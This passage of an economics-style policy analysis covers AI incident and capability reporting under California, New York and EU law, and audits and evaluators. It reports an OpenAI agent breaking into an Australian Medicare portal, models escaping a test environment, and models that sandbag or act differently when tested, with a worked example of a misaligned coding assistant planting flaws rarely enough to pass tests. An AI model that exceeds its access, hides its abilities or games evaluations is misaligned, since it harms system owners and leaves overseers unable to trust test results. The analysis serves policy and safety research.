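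The law makes early reporting fairly easy. The state asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it can amend its report. Members of the public can also report incidents, which raises the chance that the state will find out about one the developer didn't report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives both groups a link to the same confidential portal.

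Reports are exempt from requests under the state's public records act, so a company risks less by confessing. But the protection is much weaker than NASA's. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The section doesn't reduce penalties for developers that report or stop the state from using their reports against them.

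Penalties for concealment are low. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected fine would be at most $50,000. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would outweigh the harm from reporting only if that harm were below $1 million. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Unless the company fears the scandal of a cover-up, it has little financial reason to report.

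The definition of a critical safety incident narrows the duty further. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceptive behaviour counts if the model gets around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Many near misses fall below these thresholds, although near misses are the main source of lessons in aviation.

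From 2027, California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If only two or three developers have reported anything, readers may be able to guess which one a summary describes. Developers will probably take this into account when deciding how to classify a doubtful case.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares it with SB 53, using the amendments New York's legislature was considering in February 2026. The two laws define incidents similarly, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report one, instead of 15 days. It also fines repeat offenders up to $3 million.

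According to KPMG, New York's law has no counterpart to California's public-records exemption, so a developer's report there is at greater risk of becoming public. The developer also has to report sooner than in California, when it knows less about what happened. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about risk. A careful lawyer might advise a company to say as little as possible in a report due in three days.

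#### The European Union

The EU has two reporting channels. One is Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may cover few incidents before then. Providers normally have 15 days to report, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure, and their first report may be incomplete.

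Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, developers send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

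A company that breaks the EU's rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the maximum fine amounts to an expected loss of €30 million, which is enough to outweigh substantial damage from reporting. The Commission may impose much less than the maximum.

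| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2–15 days under the Code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | No | Separate confidentiality rules |

All these duties depend on the developer's own records. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must include details such as which tools an AI agent used or what it stored in its memory. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.) If nobody notices a gradual attack for seven months, the evidence may be gone.

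### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

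| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

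OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past runs. It had begun the review after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had waited to tell the agency because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have told the agency much sooner. He also agreed, Information Age reported, that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

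Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, OpenAI had little to fear from silence in this case, because discovery was unlikely and no reporting law applied. Reporting was certain to bring criticism. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

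OpenAI reported anyway, so its decision must have depended on more than the expected fine. It had found many incidents at once and has told more than 100 organisations about them. Hiding one would have required many people to keep quiet, and a leak would have cast doubt on every other disclosure. Some of its staff may also have thought the agency had a right to know. We can't infer from this case how common such honesty is, because we don't hear about incidents that companies successfully conceal.

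The SB 53 definition would probably not have covered the breach, which apparently injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk. If it had, and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. Either deadline would have brought the report forward by at least two weeks but would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach.

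#### What happened to the report

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia's security team found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the problem. The agency rated the impact as low and first told the national cyber intelligence agency that afternoon. The AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it.

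The documents also show that the victim of an incident may not want it made public. On 18 September, the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. The agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Coordinating an announcement can be reasonable while a weakness can still be exploited, but the portal had already been offline for three days. If a company had to notify only the victim, both would have an interest in keeping quiet, so a regulator that wants to learn from incidents needs its own copy of the report.

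### Australia's response

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the announcement. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is more cautious than that headline. It is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

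The Australian government plans a new AI safety regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties, and it intends to introduce legislation in 2027. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties, because the agent's actions apparently broke no existing law.

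In the model, heavier penalties for concealment and lighter ones for prompt reports work together. Kaplow and Shavell show that the threat of prison for people who hide an offence can make confession attractive even though nobody goes to prison in equilibrium. A "failure to prevent" offence would have this effect only if the law clearly treated a prompt report as a defence or at least a reason for leniency. If a report could start a prosecution, the offence would make both reporting and staying silent riskier.

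Australia requires businesses that pay a ransom after a ransomware attack to report it, but the law restricts how officials may use the report and whether it can serve as evidence against the business. The government has not yet said whether its AI law will follow this model, or whether the regulator that receives reports under that law will also impose the fines.

### Early notice or a full investigation

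OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but they have been less definite about timing. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would notify the authorities within days or sooner. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* to contact victims immediately once the company was confident that an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline. He said some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once.

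Delay is dangerous if someone else can use the same weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a criminal finds it. The chance that this happens is then about 25% over the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, compared with 3% over three days. The real risk may be much higher. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

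Notice can also come too early. OpenAI uses AI to flag suspicious records for its staff to examine, and some of the flags will be false alarms. If only one flag in 20 were a real intrusion, sending notice immediately would produce 19 false alarms for every true one. Security teams that receive too many false alarms will start to ignore the notices, and Services Australia took days to confirm even a correct report.

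A deadline that starts when the company feels confident is hard to enforce, because the company decides how long to keep investigating and may put off the check that would settle the matter. A regulator could instead start the clock at an event that leaves a record, such as when a member of the security team first confirms that an agent entered an outside system without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI's clock would have started no later than the record its team had made by 12 August.

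European aviation regulators ask for a brief notice within days and an analysis later, so companies don't have to choose between reporting quickly and reporting fully. The EU's Code of Practice and California's right to amend a report allow something similar for AI. This works only if a company does not risk a penalty for honest mistakes in its first notice. Kwon said that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

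None of this gives a company a reason to look for incidents. OpenAI says its review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If the duty to report begins only at discovery, a developer can avoid both the expense and the duty by not searching. The EPA dealt with this by giving its full discount only to firms that found their violations through systematic audits. An AI regulator could do the same, or require developers to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals and fine those that don't, even if there was nothing to find.

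## Reporting what a model can do

A company that never searches for incidents may still hear about them from a victim, but a dangerous capability has no victims until someone uses it. If nobody tests whether a model can break into a power company's network, the developer has nothing to report, and the first outsider to learn about the capability may be a criminal who uses it. So the regulator has to get developers both to test their models thoroughly and to report the results honestly.

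### What a test can prove

Success on a task shows that a model can do it. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writes a program that exploits it, an expert can confirm this by running the program. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions.

Suppose one model in five has a dangerous capability, and a test reveals it in 60% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 9%. If a hurried test reveals the capability in only 20% of those models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%. To interpret "we found nothing", the regulator has to know how thoroughly the developer tested.

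Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour outside evaluators find is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. These evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks with a model and often have only days. A model's success on a standard test may also overstate its ability, since the model may have seen the answers during training.

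One-sided evidence also prevents the unravelling described earlier, in which developers with good records disclosed them and others could infer that the silent developers had bad ones. The developer of a safe model cannot conclusively prove that the model is safe, and the developer of a dangerous model could prove what the model can do but prefers not to.

#### Models that behave differently under test

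A clean result may also come from a model that performs differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced AI systems may do something similar, or deliberately score below their real ability (sandbagging).

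Such deception doesn't require a model to have intentions, or a programmer to have planned it. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked for it during certain periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and fast the rest of the time. In an early, less successful example from a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had been told that a high score in biology would prevent its release. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, but it then identified the situation as a likely test of ethics and answered correctly.

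Kovařík and colleagues show how much a safety argument depends on what one assumes about a model's ability to recognise tests. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks before using it on 10,000. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it tends to produce unsafe code. If a misaligned assistant did so at random on 1% of tasks, the chance that an assistant that passed every test was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test, it would pass just as an aligned one would, and the company would learn nothing from the results.

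In an intermediate case with the same figures, the assistant can't tell tests from real work, the company spots every flaw during testing, and the assistant behaves as if it wanted to plant as many flaws as possible after release. Its best strategy is to write unsafe code on about one task in 1,000. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. Preventing a system from recognising tests therefore helps, but much less than the simple calculation suggests.

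### Reasons not to test

Return to the developer for whom a restriction costs $10 million, and suppose for now that a test always gives the right answer and costs nothing. The table shows what an average release is worth to the developer, in millions of dollars, if the regulator can't check what it reports:

| | Regulator restricts only after a report of D | Regulator also restricts untested models |
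|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 10 | 0 |
| Tests and reports truthfully | 8 | 8 |
| Reports S whatever the test finds | 10 | 10 |

Under the first rule, an honest developer loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average by testing, so it prefers not to test. Under the second, testing and reporting truthfully is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 more than not testing, so the developer has a reason to test. But the rule gives it no reason to be honest, because a false report of S is worth 10.

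If the regulator demands records proving that the developer ran a test, the developer can still choose a weak one. If it reports honestly, a test that reveals 60% of dangerous models leaves it with 8.8 on average, while one that reveals 10% leaves it with 9.8. Even an honest developer would therefore prefer the weakest test that the regulator accepts.

#### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

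Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied this problem in ordinary markets in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. They found, in what they called a paradoxical result, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, the unravelling argument applies, so the seller has to test and publish to escape suspicion. When the law forces sellers to publish what they know, buyers can believe that a silent seller knows nothing, so the seller can avoid testing without raising suspicion.

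Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study companies that pay different amounts to learn how risky their products are. More companies pay to find out if they can keep bad results to themselves. Consumers may be better off under voluntary disclosure, because they hear good results about more products, and this benefit can outweigh the harm of not hearing the bad ones.

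That argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company can prove whatever it learns, but a developer can't prove that a capability is absent. Evidence that a model is dangerous is also what a safety regulator most needs. Secret testing would still do some good if the developer chose to fix or shelve its worst models, since it needs the tests to identify them.

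Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. In his model, sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on information, partly because they can profit from good news and hide the rest. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that mandatory disclosure gives the ideal outcome only if the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating.

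An AI developer usually starts with better information, from earlier models and from training. Suppose one developer thinks its model has a 60% chance of being dangerous and another thinks 5%. Under the rule that restricts only reported dangers, the first would lose 6 on average from an honest test and the second would lose 0.5. If each also gains 1 from testing for other reasons, only the second will test. The regulator should therefore treat an untested model as more dangerous than average.

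Heavier fines for hiding results can backfire by discouraging developers from testing. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. Suppose testing is worth 1 to a developer for its own product planning, the chance of finding a danger is 0.2, and reporting a danger would cost the developer 10. If the regulator seldom catches concealment, the developer tests and hides any dangerous result. Once the expected fine for hiding one exceeds 5, the average cost of testing exceeds its value (0.2 × 5 = 1), so the developer stops testing. An expected fine above 10 would make the developer report any danger it found, but testing would then cost it 2 on average, so it still wouldn't test. If testing were worth 3 to the developer, the same fine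 would produce both tests and honest reports.

The regulator could order developers to run certain tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if a government can fully control what companies test, but they doubt that it knows enough to do so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists fire for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and new models would keep adding to them.

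### Looking powerful and looking safe

So far, the developer has only wanted to look safe. Real developers also want customers to think their models are powerful, and the two aims can conflict if the same skill makes a model both useful and dangerous.

Economists say that an agent has countervailing incentives when it may want to overstate or understate its type, depending on what that type is. Lewis and Sappington (1989) introduced the idea in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, using a model of a regulated company whose costs were private. Aguirre and Beitia (2014) explain in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* that, in this model, a company that pays more to make each unit has lower fixed costs.

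Suppose company A has fixed costs of 200 and pays 2 per unit, while company B has fixed costs of 100 and pays 3 per unit. If the regulator orders 150 units and covers the costs a company reports, A gains 50 by claiming to be B. If it orders 50 units, B gains 50 by claiming to be A. If it orders 100 units, both have total costs of 400, so neither gains by lying. Lewis and Sappington found that the best policy makes a middle range of companies produce the same amount, even though a regulator that knew their costs would order different amounts from them.

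#### One claim heard by two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, examine how a similar conflict can make unprovable claims believable. Suppose customers pay the developer 12 more if they believe that its model can find security flaws. If it can't, they soon notice and leave, so the claim brings in only 6. A regulator that believes the claim imposes a restriction, which costs 10. By making the claim, the developer gains or loses:

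| | The model has the skill | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| To customers only | 12 | 6 |
| To the regulator only | −10 | −10 |
| To both, in public | 2 | −4 |

If the developer can speak to each audience privately, it makes the claim about every model to customers and about none to the regulator, so neither audience learns anything. If it can speak only in public, it makes the claim only when it is true. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline because each audience keeps the developer honest with the other.

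This result requires opposing incentives of the right size. If the claim earned 12 even when false, the developer would gain 2 by making it about any model, after subtracting the cost of the restriction. The restriction has to cost more than a false claim earns, or every developer would make the claim, and less than a true claim earns, or none would. Here that means a cost between 6 and 12.

A second audience can also prevent honest communication. A developer might tell the regulator privately about a weakness in its safeguards because it wants help, but deny the weakness in public because customers would leave. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject will read it. A regulator therefore has reason to accept some reports in confidence, while still comparing what the developer tells it about a model's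 abilities with what the developer tells customers.

The developer may also prefer to say nothing. If customers already assume that a new model has the skill, and the regulator restricts only after a report, the developer earns 12 instead of 2 by staying silent when the model has the skill, and 6 instead of 0 when it doesn't. Similarly, a boss in Farrell and Gibbons's example won't reveal which of two employees he plans to promote, so that both stay. The regulator can rule out silence by requiring a public statement about each dangerous capability before release.

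It could also create an incentive to declare the skill. Suppose only developers that declare it may sell supervised security testing to approved customers. That right might be worth 11 to a developer whose model can do the work and 1 to one whose model can't. Declaring the skill also brings a restriction on the general release, so on balance it leaves the first developer 1 better off and the second 9 worse off. Like the earlier menu of releases and fees, this works because the two types of developer value the option differently. The drawback is that a dangerous model reaches some customers.

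### OpenAI's statement about Astra

OpenAI classifies its models by danger under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had tested an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. On 1 September, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

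One reading is that OpenAI made this admission against its own interest, because the designation required it to add safeguards during development and before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. OpenAI also gave the August notice before it was sure, which is consistent with wanting to give an early warning.

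The Critical designation could also have been advertising. Many companies would pay for a model that is so good at finding security flaws, and the designation did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as both the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level.

The public facts don't show which motive was stronger. In the example with two audiences, a public claim is credible on its own only if the restriction costs more than a false boast would earn. Outsiders don't know what the safeguards cost OpenAI or how much the claim added to its sales. If the safeguards were cheap, a developer with a weaker model might have been tempted to make the same claim.

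But a claim to have a capability is easier to test than a claim to lack one. A developer that falsely claimed a capability could be embarrassed when expert customers or outside evaluators tried the model. The safeguards weaken this check, because they are meant to stop ordinary users from seeing the most dangerous behaviour. Under either reading, the statement is still fairly good evidence that Astra has the skill. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate, since both audiences would like to hear that they are.

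It is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would disclose a danger that no customer wants. Few legitimate customers would pay for a model that helps to make biological weapons or hides its own mistakes from its supervisors. With no sales to offset the restriction, the developer in the example would lose 10 by admitting to such a capability, so it would always deny it. A regulator should not assume that because a developer is frank about cyber skills, its silence about other dangers means they are absent.

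### What outside checks can add

A regulator can rely less on a developer's motives if somebody else examines the model. Several governments and companies have adopted or promised such checks, which supply different parts of what the earlier mechanisms need:

| Check | What it supplies | What the regulator must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models that a large developer uses internally | A duty to report on models that no customer sees | The developer tests well and reports honestly |
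| Illinois: outside audits from 2028 | Someone to compare a developer's claims with its records | The auditor is independent and gets enough access |
| European Union: power for the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models | Tests that the developer does not control | The AI Office can find what the developer missed or hid |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Another party that sees what the staff see | The evaluators can speak freely and keep their access |

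California's summaries address the problem of developers disclosing nothing, but the developer still writes them. The European AI Office's power to evaluate models resembles the audits discussed earlier, because the threat of an evaluation can deter false reports even if the office seldom carries one out. Embedded evaluators could allow reports to be compared or challenged, since the developer would no longer be the only party that knew the facts. But a regulator cannot rely much on a voluntary arrangement if the developer can end it after an unwelcome finding.

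#### How much an auditor can confirm

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the developers of the most advanced models. The auditors would examine each company as a whole, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They could see confidential records and interview staff.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all advanced developers. They recommend the second, which relies less on the developer's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So a regulator can't yet treat a good audit as proof that a developer has told it everything.

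Access is one obstacle. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's training data or internal workings, and companies often refused to promise that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions. There are also few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety organisations employ only a few hundred. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) finds that most of the 24 countries it covers are weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

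Findings also go out of date. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in its system card for Astra, a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results from the new versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that major changes or incidents should trigger a new review.

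#### Fining errors as well as lies

An outside test can prove that a model is dangerous without proving that the developer knew. If the regulator fines only deliberate lies, the developer can protect itself by not testing. A fine for every false report of S, whatever the developer knew, removes that protection.

Suppose the developer has to report D or S, and an outside evaluator then finds the capability in half of the dangerous models that developers report as safe. When caught, the developer loses the value of the release, 10, and pays a fine of *F*. If it reports S without testing, it loses 0.2 × 0.5 × (10 + *F*) on average. If it runs a perfect test and reports the truth, it loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, plus the cost of the test. If the test costs 0.5, honest testing is at least as good as reporting S without testing once *F* reaches 15. A fine of that size also deters the developer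 from testing and then lying.

As with audits, the fine must be larger when the evaluator is less effective. If the evaluator has only a few days and finds 10% of the dangerous models that were reported safe, the fine *F* has to be at least 115.

The rule also punishes some honest developers. If the developer's own test detects only 60% of dangerous models, and the evaluator is as likely to detect the ones the developer missed as the ones it found, the fine has to rise from 15 to a little over 18. Developers that test and report honestly then pay it on 4% of their models. A regulator could reduce the fine for developers that show they tested thoroughly, but would then have to judge the quality of the tests.

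### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator adds little if the developer can choose which results the regulator sees. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and each evaluator independently misses half of all dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. A clean report from a single evaluator lowers the chance of danger to about 11%. If the developer privately hires three evaluators and shows one clean report whenever it has one, that report lowers the chance only to about 18%. If the regulator sees all three reports and all are clean, the chance falls to about 3%. The evaluators do the same work in the last two cases, so the difference comes from who controls the reports.

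In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who choose both a test and what to disclose. They find that simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could make it more efficient by raising the standard for a pass. This gives an AI regulator a reason to set the threshold itself and ask for detailed results, so that a developer can't choose a test its model will probably pass.

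Payment creates another conflict. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn 3 from future contracts with a developer and would lose those contracts by writing a harsh report. If it softens the report, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing 20 in reputation. It therefore loses 1 on average by softening the report, compared with 3 by being honest. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing may become a rubber stamp when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Evaluators who aren't paid by the developer may still avoid criticizing it if they need its permission to test the next model.

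A regulator could break this link by assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly increase the number of evaluators, but they find little evidence about which payment model works best and don't recommend one. They call for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an independent body to inspect the auditors.

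Insurers might also pay for tests of what a model can do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers run or require performance tests and use the scores to set premiums. An insurer that underestimates a danger pays more in claims than it planned for, so it has a reason to want accurate results. General policies currently cover most of the risk from AI agents without pricing it separately. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses surveyed reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

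But insurers' liability is limited too, because a policy caps what they pay after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance can't cover the most extreme risks and suggest special funds and government support for them. A safety regulator can therefore rely least on insurers to pay for thorough tests of the capabilities that concern it most.
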